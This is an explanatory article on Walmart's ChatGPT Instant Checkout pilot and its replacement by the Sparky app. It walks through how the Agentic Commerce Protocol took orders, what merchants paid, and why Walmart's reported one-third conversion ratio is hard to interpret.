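# Walmart's exit from ChatGPT Instant Checkout and its Sparky assistant inside ChatGPT and Gemini

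## Walmart, OpenAI and shopping inside a chatbot

On 14 October 2025 Walmart, the world's largest retailer, and the AI company OpenAI announced a deal to sell Walmart's goods inside OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Five months later Walmart dropped the arrangement and put its own assistant in ChatGPT instead. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that from November Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, the OpenAI feature for paying a merchant without leaving the chat. On 18 March 2026, the date given by the marketing news site PPC Land, the magazine WIRED reported that shoppers bought items for sale inside ChatGPT at a third of the rate of items that sent them to Walmart's website to pay. On 24 March Walmart opened an app inside ChatGPT that uses Sparky, its AI shopping assistant. The 2026 holiday season is the new arrangement's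 first.

Retailers and AI companies use the term "agentic commerce" for shopping in which an AI system finds, chooses or buys products for a person. Instant Checkout was less independent than the term suggests, because the shopper had to confirm each step before anything happened, according to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025). In Modern Retail's *ChatGPT is now 20% of Walmart's referral traffic* (2025), the analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas described AI shopping as a range that starts with plain links in a chatbot's answers, and said the industry was still very close to that start in September 2025.

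Walmart never relied on OpenAI alone. Sparky had been running on Walmart's website and apps since 2025. In January 2026, two months into the ChatGPT pilot, Walmart made a deal with Google for shopping in the Gemini chatbot, and Walmart executive David Guggina described the OpenAI arrangement as being in "very early days" (Fortune, 2026). By 4 March, when Walmart's head of AI and product, Daniel Danker, spoke at a Morgan Stanley conference, the company was signalling that it would phase out the original approach, according to Retail Insight Network. Walmart kept developing Sparky through the year, and by 5 November the assistant could recognise images and put together a shopping cart, according to *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026).

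### Three routes from a chat to a sale

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for an electric kettle under $40. The conversation can lead to a sale in three ways, which differ in how much of the sale stays with the retailer.

| Route | Who shows the product | Who takes payment | Who keeps the customer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-out | ChatGPT, until the shopper follows a link | The retailer, on its own site | The retailer |
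| Payment inside the chat | ChatGPT | The retailer, using payment details that ChatGPT passes on | OpenAI keeps the login and any saved card; the retailer keeps the order |
| The retailer's own assistant inside the chat | The retailer, once its app is open | The retailer | The retailer |

The click-out is the oldest and simplest. ChatGPT lists some kettles with links, and the shopper follows one to an online shop and uses that shop's own login, basket and payment page. ChatGPT began giving these links in August 2024, according to *Frontiers: ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, a study in *Marketing Science*. Up to the time of the study, advertisers had no influence over which links appeared.

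With payment inside the chat, the kettle appears in ChatGPT's answer with a "Buy" button beside it. The shopper taps it, checks the order, the delivery address and the card, and confirms. Fortune (2025) noted at the launch that ChatGPT subscribers could use the card that already paid for their subscription. ChatGPT sends the order and a payment token, a restricted substitute for the card number, to the merchant's computers. The merchant decides whether to accept the order and charges the card through its usual payment company, so the money doesn't pass through OpenAI. But the merchant loses the checkout page and most of what it would normally learn there, because OpenAI limited the data that merchants received to what they needed to complete the order.

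NDTV's *Walmart Partners With OpenAI To Offer Shopping On ChatGPT*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from October 2025, described a plan to link customers' existing Walmart accounts to ChatGPT automatically. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) lists account linking as a feature of the Walmart app that replaced the pilot, along with loyalty benefits and Walmart's own payment system. This suggests that Walmart may not have managed to link accounts during the pilot.

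When a retailer has its own assistant, the conversation starts in ChatGPT and moves into an app the retailer has built, where the retailer chooses which products to show and in what order. OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* for developers describes two ways to pay. The app can send the shopper to the retailer's website, or it can display cards the shopper has already saved with the retailer and take the confirmation in the chat. Both methods use the retailer's payment system. Sparky works this way in ChatGPT, with shoppers signing in to Walmart and buying through its system.

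The table also shows that the Walmart result compares two ways to pay for a product shown in ChatGPT, either in the chat or on Walmart's website. It does not compare ChatGPT shoppers with people who went to Walmart on their own.

### Conversion rate and merchant of record

Two terms from retailing come up constantly in arguments about the pilot, and the kettle will do for both.

The conversion rate is the share of people shown a product who go on to buy it. If ChatGPT shows a Walmart kettle to 1,000 people and 12 of them buy it, the rate is 1.2%. But if the kettle came with a link to Walmart's website, and 200 of the 1,000 people followed it, including all 12 buyers, then counting only website visits gives a rate of 6% for the same 12 sales. Both rates are correct, but they have different denominators. A comparison between two conversion rates means little unless both are known to count the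 same thing.

Online retailers mostly measure conversion rate by visit. *Frontiers* defines it as the share of website sessions (roughly, visits) that end in a transaction. Between February and early August 2025, links from ChatGPT brought about 4.1 million sessions to the 973 shopping sites in the study, and 44,437 of those ended in a purchase. That is about 1.1%, or one visit in 93. Since nearly all visits from chatbots end without a purchase, one conversion rate can be three times another and still be low.

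The merchant of record is the business that is legally responsible for a sale, including refunds and tax. If Walmart is the merchant of record, its name appears on the buyer's card statement, and it gives the refund if one of the 12 kettles arrives cracked. Walmart also has to deal with the dispute if the buyer contests the charge with the bank instead (a chargeback). The same applies when the sale takes place inside ChatGPT. *Agentic commerce in production*, OpenAI's guide for merchants, states that the seller, not OpenAI, is the merchant of record.

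OpenAI presented this as a benefit to merchants, who would keep control of the customer relationship. That is partly true, since a retailer that handles returns and complaints stays in touch with its customers. But under Instant Checkout, the retailer still had all the duties of a sale even though the sale no longer happened on its own page.

### What the companies announced in October 2025

OpenAI had launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025 with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, and promised that more than a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, would follow. Walmart was much better known than any of them. Walmart (2025) announced on 14 October that its customers, and members of its warehouse chain Sam's Club, would soon be able to plan meals, restock household basics or find new products by chatting with ChatGPT, and then buy immediately.

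Doug McMillon, then Walmart's chief executive, said online shopping had for years meant "a search bar and a long list of item responses". He expected an AI experience to replace this soon, using several media and adapting to the person and the situation. In the same statement, he named two ways of getting there, Sparky and partnerships such as the one with OpenAI. Walmart's own assistant was therefore part of the plan from the first day, so the switch in March 2026 was less of a reversal than it might look. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke more modestly of making everyday purchases "a little simpler".

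The companies' examples went beyond what the system could do at launch. Axios' *Walmart taps OpenAI for "AI-first" shopping through ChatGPT* gave sample requests such as planning a weeknight taco dinner or reordering staples, with checkout in a single step. But Instant Checkout initially handled only one item per purchase, and OpenAI planned to add multi-item baskets next. Walmart's offering also excluded fresh food, according to NDTV, partly because people buy much the same fresh products every week. The catalogue included clothing, entertainment, packaged food and other goods, some from third-party sellers.

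Walmart's shares still rose 5% that day and closed at a record high. Michael Lasser, an analyst at the bank UBS, wrote that the offering should set Walmart apart from competitors as more people used ChatGPT to find products.

### What each company wanted

Danker, who had joined Walmart that year from the grocery delivery company Instacart, said the deal would offer convenience in a way that "meets customers where they are", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Walmart Partners With OpenAI to Offer Shopping on ChatGPT* (2025).

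There was some evidence that Walmart's customers had begun using ChatGPT. Modern Retail reported estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic firm, that one in five of Walmart's referral clicks (visits that arrive through a link on another site) came from ChatGPT in August 2025, up 15% from July. But referral clicks made up less than 5% of all visits to Walmart and similar retailers, so ChatGPT was the source of under 1% of visits to Walmart's site. Walmart was therefore pursuing growth rather than a large number of shoppers already coming from ChatGPT.

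The potential audience was large, however. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard estimated that about 2% of ChatGPT queries were about shopping. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, that is about 50 million shopping queries. Few of these would have come from people ready to buy, since someone can ask what a pair of Nikes costs without planning to buy them, but a retailer could reasonably want its products in the answers.

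Amazon's absence made the opening more attractive. Amazon had blocked many of the automated programs that AI companies use to read websites, so ChatGPT could not offer live links to Amazon products. Scot Wingo, whose company ReFiBuy helps retailers sell through AI systems, estimated that this kept 600 million Amazon listings out of AI shopping. Amazon had a $56 billion advertising business to protect, which depends on people browsing its own pages. Walmart left its site open to the same programs. Hari Vasudev, chief technology officer of Walmart's US business, expected common standards that would in time let outside shopping agents deal directly with retailers' systems. Walmart had about 420 million products and could fill much of the gap Amazon had left, but the pilot put only about one in 2,100 of them on sale inside the chat.

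Joining Instant Checkout may also have made a retailer more visible. OpenAI said that it did not favour Instant Checkout items in its results and that merchants' fees did not affect them. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly on whether Instant Checkout was available, along with price, quality and stock. That gave sellers of widely stocked branded goods a real incentive to join. Walmart has not publicly given this as a reason for the deal.

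Reuters' *OpenAI working on payment checkout system within ChatGPT, FT reports* (2025) relayed in July that OpenAI planned to build a checkout into ChatGPT and charge merchants a commission on the orders they fulfilled, which would give it income beyond subscriptions. The whole industry was under considerable pressure to find such income. The consultancy Bain & Company projected that by 2030 AI companies would need about $2 trillion a year to pay for computing and would fall some $800 billion short. ChatGPT was sending shoppers to retailers without charging them, but Kaziukėnas warned that this traffic "will not be free in the future".

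When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September, it described its charge only as a small fee on completed purchases, with no cost to the shopper. Walmart's rate is not public, and Total Retail's *Walmart Teams With OpenAI for Direct Purchases Within ChatGPT* noted that the retailer disclosed no financial terms. The closest available figure is a 4% fee for Shopify merchants, or $1.60 on a $40 kettle, which the technology publication The Information reported, according to InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information*. Walmart's rate could have been quite different, given its size. Because the fee applied only to purchases completed in the chat, OpenAI earned no fee from a shopper who looked at a kettle there and didn't buy it, or who followed a link and bought it on Walmart's website.

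## September to November 2025: how Instant Checkout took an order

Instant Checkout ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe and published on the day of the launch. ACP specifies the messages that ChatGPT and a shop's computers must send each other when somebody wants to buy something. Anyone could build on it, but selling through ChatGPT required OpenAI's approval, according to OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*.

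To join Instant Checkout, a merchant had to send OpenAI a list of its products, make its order system respond to ChatGPT's messages, and accept a payment token in place of a card number, according to OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* documentation. The merchant could keep its existing warehouse, tax software and payment company.

PPC Land reports that protein supplements were among Walmart's best sellers in the pilot, so this section uses a $50 tub of protein powder as an example. The prices below are made up. The steps come from the public documents, and Walmart's own connection to ChatGPT may have differed in places.

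### The product feed

Before anyone could buy the tub in ChatGPT, the merchant had to enter it in a product feed, a data file with one row for each item a shopper can buy. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* explains this structure, in which chocolate and vanilla tubs take a row each. In a guide for merchants written three days after the launch, Bæk (2025) listed the fields every row needed, including a title, a description, a link, a picture, the price and the number in stock.

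Each row also had two yes-or-no switches. The search switch let ChatGPT show the tub in its answers, and the checkout switch let shoppers buy it there. A merchant could turn on search alone and leave the sale to its own website, but it could not turn on checkout without search. Since the switches were set row by row, a retailer could choose to sell only a small part of its catalogue in the chat. Checkout now requires an integration that OpenAI enables separately.

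The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Product Feed Spec* required a product's row in the feed to link to the seller's privacy policy and terms of service if checkout was turned on. Merchants could send OpenAI new data every 15 minutes, but a price could still change or a product could sell out between updates. The protocol therefore requires the merchant to confirm the price and stock again once the shopper starts to buy.

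OpenAI's current rules also keep some goods out of the feed, including alcohol, nicotine, weapons and prescription medicines. Protein powder is allowed, but a general retailer with a pharmacy could not have offered everything it sells under these rules.

### The question and the ranking

Suppose the shopper asks ChatGPT for a protein powder that dissolves easily and costs less than $60. ChatGPT searches the web for suitable products and shows a few. At launch, OpenAI said these results were unsponsored and ranked purely on relevance. It didn't publish a formula, but it tells merchants in its documentation that reviews, pictures and "performance signals" in the feed they supply improve a product's ranking.

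If several merchants sell the same tub of powder, ChatGPT also ranks the merchants. One factor on OpenAI's list is whether a merchant is the "primary seller", a term the launch post doesn't define. If it means the brand that makes the product, a supplement company with its own Shopify store would have had an advantage over Walmart in selling its own powder, and Walmart would have had to make up for it on price or stock.

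Up to this point, only OpenAI has any information about the shopper. It has the conversation and the list of products that ChatGPT displayed. Stripe and the merchant have none, because ACP has no message for reporting that ChatGPT displayed a product. The merchant can count the checkouts that shoppers start and finish. To calculate a conversion rate per person shown the product, it also needs the number of people who saw it, which only OpenAI can count.

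### From the "Buy" button to a total

The shopper chooses the tub and taps "Buy". ChatGPT sends the merchant a create message with the product's identifier and the quantity, and the merchant's computers open a checkout session, the record of one purchase in progress. Their reply must contain the full state of the order, including the price, any discount, tax, delivery options and total. If the tub has just sold out, the reply includes an out-of-stock error for ChatGPT to display.

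The merchant calculates all of these amounts itself, according to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers*. This is sensible because even if ChatGPT quotes an old price in its answer, the price at checkout comes from the merchant.

Without an address, the merchant can't work out the delivery options or the final tax, so it marks the session as not ready for payment. Once the shopper gives an address, ChatGPT sends it in an update message and the merchant returns a fuller total. In OpenAI's sample order, the merchant selects the cheapest delivery option by default. If the shopper switches to express delivery, ChatGPT sends a second update and the merchant recalculates the total. In this example, only the tub of powder itself is taxable.

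| ChatGPT's message | What is new in it | Delivery | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | One tub at $50 | Unknown | Unknown | $50 so far |
| Update | Home address | $5, standard | $4 | $59 |
| Update | Choice of express | $12, express | $4 | $66 |
| Complete | Payment token | $12, express | $4 | $66 |

ACP has two other messages, one to cancel a session and one to request its current state from the merchant. Once the purchase is complete, the merchant's computers should reject a cancel message, so a shopper who changes their mind has to contact the merchant.

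If the connection fails just after ChatGPT sends the complete message, ChatGPT may send it again, and the shopper could end up with two tubs. To prevent this, each message carries a unique key. A merchant that receives the same message with the same key twice must return its original answer instead of creating another order. OpenAI required merchants to test this before they went live.

By now the merchant knows which product the shopper wants, and has a name, an email address and a delivery address. It doesn't know what the shopper asked ChatGPT or which other powders ChatGPT suggested, because the messages have no field for the conversation.

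The September 2025 messages also had no field for a customer account or loyalty number. A merchant could reply with an error saying that the shopper must sign in, but the messages had no place for ChatGPT to put the login. Walmart and OpenAI would therefore have needed something beyond the published messages to link customers' accounts as planned.

### Confirmation and the payment token

The shopper now sees the tub, address, express delivery, $66 total and card, and confirms. The merchant must not charge the card before then, and it never needs to see the card number. OpenAI sends the card details to Stripe, which returns a payment token, and ChatGPT passes the token to the merchant in the "complete" message.

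The token is useful because of its limits, which OpenAI sets based on what the shopper has chosen. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* page lists them. In this example, the token works once, for up to $66, for this merchant and this checkout session, and expires at a fixed time. A thief who copied it could not spend it at another shop, and the merchant could not use it to charge $80 or save it for a later order. A fixed maximum would be awkward for groceries sold by weight, where the final price can depend on what the picker puts in the bag, but Walmart had left fresh food out of the pilot.

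OpenAI's request to Stripe for the token contains the card details, the spending limit, identifiers for the merchant and the session, and a fraud score. It has no dedicated field for the goods, so Stripe can see that a particular merchant may charge a particular card up to $66, but not necessarily that the money is for protein powder.

Stripe did not process the card transactions for every merchant, although Dallas Innovates' *Walmart Partners With OpenAI to Bring ChatGPT-Powered Shopping to Customers* described that as its role. Merchants that already used Stripe could switch on ChatGPT payments with as little as one line of code, according to OpenAI, and Stripe then charged the card. Merchants with another payment company could keep it and use Stripe only for the token. OpenAI could also send the card details directly to the merchant's own payment company, or to a large merchant with its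 own secure card storage. A retailer of Walmart's size could have used any of these options.

The complete message carries only the token, the buyer's details and the billing address. It has no field for evidence that the shopper agreed, so the merchant has to trust that ChatGPT asked for confirmation. If a shopper later tells the bank that they never ordered the powder, the merchant has to answer the dispute. PPC Land reports that the payments industry saw this as a general problem with AI shopping, and that Mastercard and Google introduced a standard called Verifiable Intent in March 2026 to provide cryptographic proof of a shopper's authorisation.

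### Fraud, delivery and refunds

All three companies help fight fraud, but the merchant decides whether to sell. OpenAI attaches at least one risk signal to its request for the token. The only type in the specification is for card testing, in which criminals make purchases to find out which stolen card numbers still work. The signal includes a score and a recommendation to authorise the payment, send it for manual review or block it. Stripe, or whichever payment company issues the token, receives the signal with the card details. The merchant then runs its own checks on the payment and the order, and accepts or declines.

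The merchant had less information for detecting fraud than it would have had on its own website. ChatGPT's messages came from OpenAI's servers, so the merchant saw OpenAI's network address instead of the shopper's, and it had not tracked the shopper's browsing. A retailer that relied on such clues would have had to do without them or find a substitute. It could still hold an order for manual review, and it could tell ChatGPT that the bank wanted an extra identity check before payment.

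If the checks pass, the merchant charges $66 through its payment company, creates the order and sends ChatGPT an order number, and ChatGPT shows the shopper a confirmation. The merchant then packs and ships the tub as it would any other. As the parcel moves, the merchant's system sends ChatGPT status updates such as "confirmed", "shipped" and "fulfilled". It also has to provide a link to an order page that requires only the shopper's email address, so someone without an account can track the parcel.

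As the merchant of record, the shop also collects sales tax and handles refunds. It can refund the card or give store credit, and it then reports the amount to ChatGPT to keep the order there up to date.

OpenAI limited the data that merchants received but collected more itself. It had the shopper's original question, the products ChatGPT showed, the purchase, and whether the tub was delivered or refunded. The merchant knew about the purchase and what followed, but not what led to it. This was a substantial loss for a retailer that wanted to know why people chose one powder over another.

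### What merchants paid OpenAI

Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics* reports that a Shopify spokesperson confirmed the 4% fee for Shopify merchants from 26 January 2026. PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* notes that this was on top of Shopify's own charges. Walmart had joined Instant Checkout in November, before this rate applied.

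Marketplace Pulse compared the rate with the 15% that Amazon typically charges independent sellers. On the $50 tub, OpenAI would collect $2 and Amazon $7.50, before any advertising spending.

OpenAI's 4% fee was lower than Amazon's, but Shopify merchants could reach ChatGPT's users without paying it, which Amazon sellers can't easily do on Amazon. The Information's reporter Ann Gehan, quoted by InternetRetailing, explained that merchants could switch off direct selling on each AI platform and their products would still appear in answers, with links to their own websites. Merchants therefore paid the 4% for the checkout, not the listing. The checkout was worth the fee only if it brought in sales that a free link would have lost, or at least earned the merchant a better place in the ranking.

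### Walmart's version

OpenAI had opened Instant Checkout only to ChatGPT users in the United States on its Free, Plus and Pro plans. These users could buy any of the roughly 200,000 Walmart products in the pilot, one item at a time.

For televisions and some other goods, shoppers still had to click through to Walmart's website to buy. According to PPC Land, Walmart already knew that the one-item checkout was a poor fit for a television, because buyers wouldn't be prompted to add HDMI cables and would then find the set frustrating to install. On its own website, Walmart could suggest the cables and put them in the same basket. Buying a single item is much less of a problem with protein powder, which needs no accessories.

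So Walmart sold different products in the chat than through links, and it had sorted them partly by how well they suited a one-item purchase. Any comparison of how well the two groups sold has to allow for that, as well as for the different ways of paying.

### Where the one-item limit came from

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout with the one-item limit, but ACP had no such limit. In the version of the checkout specification dated 12 September 2025, more than two weeks before the launch, the create message contains a list of one or more items, with no maximum set. Each item has its own quantity. ChatGPT can replace the list in an update message, and the specification explains how a merchant should label a warning about the second product in an order.

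Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints*, a guide for merchants, gives an example of an order for more than one product. The shopper starts with two units of one product, then changes the order to three units and adds a different product. The merchant returns two line items, for $30 and $5, and adds $1.50 for delivery and $1 in tax, for a total of $37.50. One payment token covers the whole order. With the same messages, a shopper could have bought the protein powder and a shaker bottle together.

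When Walmart announced its deal, Grocery Dive reported both the limit and OpenAI's plan to lift it. Walmart therefore knew about the limit when it joined, and presumably hoped OpenAI would remove it fairly soon. Shoppers turned out to dislike buying items one at a time.

Removing it would still not have given Walmart's customers their usual way of shopping, because ACP had limits of its own. Each checkout session allowed one delivery address and one delivery option, so a merchant sending an order in several parcels had to combine them into a single choice for the shopper. The September version covered shipping and digital delivery but not store pickup, a drawback for Walmart, which has more than 4,600 stores in the United States. Each payment token named one merchant, so a shopper buying from Walmart and an Etsy seller would have needed two checkouts regardless of how OpenAI handled baskets.

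The more serious gap for Walmart was that ChatGPT could not access a customer's existing basket. Under the September specification, ChatGPT started a new session with the products the shopper had picked in the chat, and the specification included no message for checking what was already in the Walmart basket or adding to it. If a customer put milk and batteries in the Walmart app on Monday and bought protein powder through ChatGPT on Wednesday, the powder would have been a separate order, even if Instant Checkout had supported multiple items.

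ACP's developers later added tools for managing a shopping cart before checkout. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* overview lists these tools and names Meta as a third creator of the standard. Walmart's pilot began with the September design, and its customers bought the tub of protein powder as a separate order with its own delivery and payment.

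## November 2025 to March 2026: what the pilot measured

Walmart has disclosed one conversion figure from the pilot, a ratio. In an interview WIRED published on 18 March 2026, Danker said that products sold inside ChatGPT converted at a third of the rate of products that required a click-out. WIRED's "conversion rate" is the share of people shown a product who bought it, not the share of website visits that ended in a purchase. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* repeated the figure the following week, comparing purchases completed in the chat with purchases that sent the shopper to Walmart's website.

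Danker did not give the two rates behind the ratio. They could be 1% and 3%, or 0.1% and 0.3%, and the second pair would mean that very few shoppers bought by either route. He also did not give the number of orders or a margin of error. If 5 people in 500 bought in the chat and 15 in 500 bought through links, the rate through links would be three times as high, but the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 8. With a hundred times as many people and orders, the range would narrow to between 2.7 and 3.3. Walmart had about 200,000 products on sale for about four months, so it probably had enough orders to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

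Some reports wrongly described this gap between the two routes as a fall over time. The short description attached to Albu's article reports a sharp fall in conversion rates, although the article itself compares the two routes correctly. Goodwin, in *Walmart says ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than its own website*, concluded that moving the checkout into the chat "reduced conversion rates by about 66%". That would be right if the same products had sold three times as well with a link, but Danker compared two different groups of products and gave no earlier rate. According to EMARKETER's *Walmart launches ChatGPT app, powered by Sparky*, he did blame the checkout, mainly because shoppers could buy only one item at a time, but the ratio alone can't confirm that it was the cause.

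### Counting the people who saw a product

Under WIRED's definition, both rates use the same denominator, regardless of how people could pay. Albu instead compared the in-chat rate with the rate "when users clicked through" to Walmart's website, and the latter sounds like a rate per visitor.

This difference could reverse the result. In the earlier kettle example, the link led to 12 sales, a rate of 1.2% per person shown and 6% per visitor. Suppose ChatGPT shows a similar kettle with a "Buy" button to another 1,000 people, and 20 buy it. The button sells eight more kettles, and its rate per person shown is higher, at 2% compared with 1.2%. But if its 2% is compared with the link's 6% per visitor, the button appears to do only a third as well.

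People rarely follow links out of ChatGPT. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Over ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT made no such visit. These figures cover all uses of ChatGPT, and the share of sessions leading to a visit is presumably higher for shopping questions. Still, a shopper who leaves the chat for a shop's website has already shown more interest than one who only reads the answer. A rate that counted only those visitors would therefore include a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who is in them.

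WIRED's definition is the best guide available because the magazine spoke to Danker directly, but it is still somewhat uncertain. To apply it, Walmart would have needed OpenAI's count of the people who saw each product, and Walmart hasn't said whose counts it used.

The results also depend on how long Walmart counted sales after a visit. In Walmart's *ICR Conference 2026 Transcript* (2026), Danker told investors in January that customers add things to their Walmart basket over several days before paying. Someone who follows a link on Monday, puts a drill in the basket and pays on Thursday is a buyer if Walmart counts sales for a week, but not if it counts only the first visit. Similarly, if someone sees the drill in ChatGPT, ignores the "Buy" button and orders it in the Walmart app that evening, Walmart makes the sale but the in-chat rate goes down.

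### What people bought

Danker had described the pilot's orders to investors before WIRED published the ratio, and his descriptions are hard to reconcile. On 13 January he said that people were using ChatGPT for things they buy rarely and need to explore first, such as choosing a television to suit a wall or a games console. He didn't yet know whether the buyers differed from other customers in age or income. On 4 March, according to Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026), he said the two top sellers were vitamin supplements and protein supplements.

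People tend to buy supplements repeatedly, and televisions were among the goods Walmart sold only by click-out. The January answer may have covered both routes, or the television may have been only an example. Either way, the answer is weak evidence about what people bought with the "Buy" button.

In March, Danker credited the supplement sales to Sparky inside ChatGPT, and Digital Commerce 360 reported them that way. But a few minutes later in the same talk, he said that the version then running was "native checkout", which let customers buy without visiting Walmart, and that Sparky would replace it within a month. PPC Land's account of the WIRED interview lists the supplements as top sellers under Instant Checkout, which fits the timing better.

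According to PPC Land, the supplements sold especially well to people who had asked ChatGPT about GLP-1 weight-loss drugs and received advice to take in more nutrients. Two weeks before the interview, Danker had only guessed at this, saying the conversation "probably began" with somebody who had just started on the drugs. The published checkout messages to merchants did not include the shopper's conversation. OpenAI may have told Walmart what buyers had been asking, but neither company has said so. The explanation is plausible, but it may rest on little more than strong sales of protein powder.

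PPC Land also lists five categories that together made up more than half of all Instant Checkout orders: automotive, beauty, home management, hardware, and tools. Supplements don't obviously belong to any of them, but can still top the list as a single kind of product because each category combines orders for many different products. Walmart gave no separate share for any of the five categories or for supplements.

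Successful products also tended to cost enough to avoid the extra charges Walmart adds to small orders. A $7 charge on a $9 pack of screws, for example, would nearly double the price. On the website, the shopper could avoid the charge by adding other items to the order. This put cheap products at a particular disadvantage in the chat, so the in-chat rate depended partly on how many of them Walmart offered there.

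Danker told the March conference that people could have bought the same things through ChatGPT as in the Walmart app but hadn't, which he took as evidence that ChatGPT brought in additional sales. However, the most popular searches in the app were for bananas, bread, milk and eggs, and Walmart had kept fresh food such as bananas out of the pilot. Some of the difference in what people bought therefore came from the catalogue.

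A list of best sellers also doesn't show which products converted well. If ChatGPT shows protein powder to a million people and 0.2% buy it, and shows a car battery to 10,000 people and 4% buy it, the powder gets 2,000 orders and the battery gets 400, even though the battery's conversion rate is 20 times higher. Supplements may have ranked first simply because many people ask ChatGPT about their health.

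### How the choice of products could produce the ratio

In November 2025, as the pilot began, Danker told investors that many of the conversations Walmart hoped to reach would not start with any plan to shop. Walmart's *FY '26 Buyside Investor Call* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks how to get a wine stain out of a carpet and ends up ordering a stain remover. That person may well try vinegar before buying anything, while somebody who asks which 55-inch television to buy has probably already decided to get one. If Walmart sold the stain remover in the chat and the television by click-out, the click-out shoppers would be more likely to buy even if both ways of paying worked equally well.

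A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose cheap goods convert at 1% and costly goods at 5%, however the shopper pays, so the checkout makes no difference. ChatGPT shows products with a "Buy" button to 1,000 people, 90% of whom see something cheap. It shows products with links to another 1,000, only 20% of whom see something cheap.

| Route | Shown cheap goods | Buyers at 1% | Shown costly goods | Buyers at 5% | Overall rate |
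|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the chat | 900 | 9 | 100 | 5 | 1.4% |
| Click-out | 200 | 2 | 800 | 40 | 4.2% |

The in-chat rate is a third of the click-out rate, as in Danker's ratio, although no shopper in the example cares how they pay.

The mix can even hide an advantage for in-chat checkout. If the "Buy" button raised both in-chat rates by a quarter, to 1.25% and 6.25%, the overall in-chat rate would be 1.75%, still far below 4.2%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) gives the classic medical example, in which one kidney stone treatment has a higher overall success rate than another but a lower rate for both small and large stones. This can happen when doctors give that treatment mostly to patients with small stones, who are easier to cure.

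The example works only with rather extreme numbers. Any weighted average of 1% and 5% lies between them, so the product mix alone can produce a threefold gap only if some products convert at least three times as well as others. The mix must also differ greatly between the two routes. If 50% of people in the chat and 30% of those on the click-out route saw cheap goods, the overall rates would be 3% and 3.8%, and most of Danker's gap would need another explanation.

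The mix could also have worked in the opposite direction, since people often hesitate longer over a television than over a tube of glue. If the two rates were swapped, so that cheap goods converted at 5% and costly goods at 1%, the proportions in the table would give a conversion rate of 4.6% in the chat and 1.8% for the click-out route, assuming the checkout had no effect. For the in-chat rate to be a third of the click-out rate, the checkout would have to drive away nearly nine in ten buyers, cutting the in-chat rate to 0.6%. The effect of Instant Checkout could therefore be much smaller or much larger than the ratio implies.

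Walmart presumably knows its rates for each product and still concluded that the checkout was at fault, which is some evidence that it was. But Walmart announced the ratio along with a replacement built around its own assistant, so it had a reason to publish an unflattering figure about the old system. The checkout and the choice of products probably both contributed, but nobody outside the two companies can work out how much each did.

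Company figures that favor AI shopping need the same care. PPC Land reports that Microsoft credited its Copilot assistant with 194% higher conversion, or nearly three times the rate, when shoppers clearly intended to buy. PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that by December 2026 Walmart was finding that people who arrived from AI shopping agents were more inclined to buy, but these people had already reached Walmart, and many had already decided to buy.

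### What a randomised test would look like

To separate the effect of the checkout from that of the products, OpenAI and Walmart would have had to offer the same products through both checkouts and randomly assign shoppers to one or the other, and nothing published suggests that they did.

Such a test could start once ChatGPT has chosen a Walmart product to show. It would randomly give each shopper either a "Buy" button or a link to the product's page on Walmart's website, and the shopper would keep that version for the whole test. The assignment has to come after the ranking, because ChatGPT took Instant Checkout into account when it ranked merchants selling the same item, so the button might otherwise change who sees the product. The answer, picture and price would be the same in both versions. The results would include everyone who saw the product, including those who did nothing. Sales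 would count if they happened within a fixed period, perhaps a week, even if the shopper paid in the Walmart app.

A gap as large as the one Danker reported would show up quickly. By the usual statistical standards, telling a conversion rate of 1% from one of 3% takes about 800 people in each group. Detecting a 3% improvement, from 3% to 3.09%, would take more than half a million in each group. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which covers randomised experiments with AI tools at an online retailer, points out that even a 2–3% increase in sales can be worth having on a large shopping site.

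Those experiments compared customers who got the AI tool with customers who got the ordinary version, and measured conversion, basket value, returns and ratings. All of these would matter to Walmart. A button that sells one tub of protein powder may have the same conversion rate as a link, but a customer who follows the link might add three more items to the order.

The companies would also need to check that the draw had worked. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) recommends comparing the planned sizes of the groups with the actual ones, since a mismatch can reveal a selection effect. If an even split produced 50,000 people with buttons and 48,000 with links, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The system might have counted people in the link group only after Walmart's page loaded, and so missed those who gave up while waiting.

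Walmart could have run a rougher version without OpenAI's help. The product feed had a separate checkout switch for each item, so Walmart could have chosen suitable products, turned the switch on for a random half and left links on the rest. The drawback is that ChatGPT's ranking might have shown the products with buttons more often and to different people. Even so, this would have been much better than excluding televisions because Walmart expected them to do badly.

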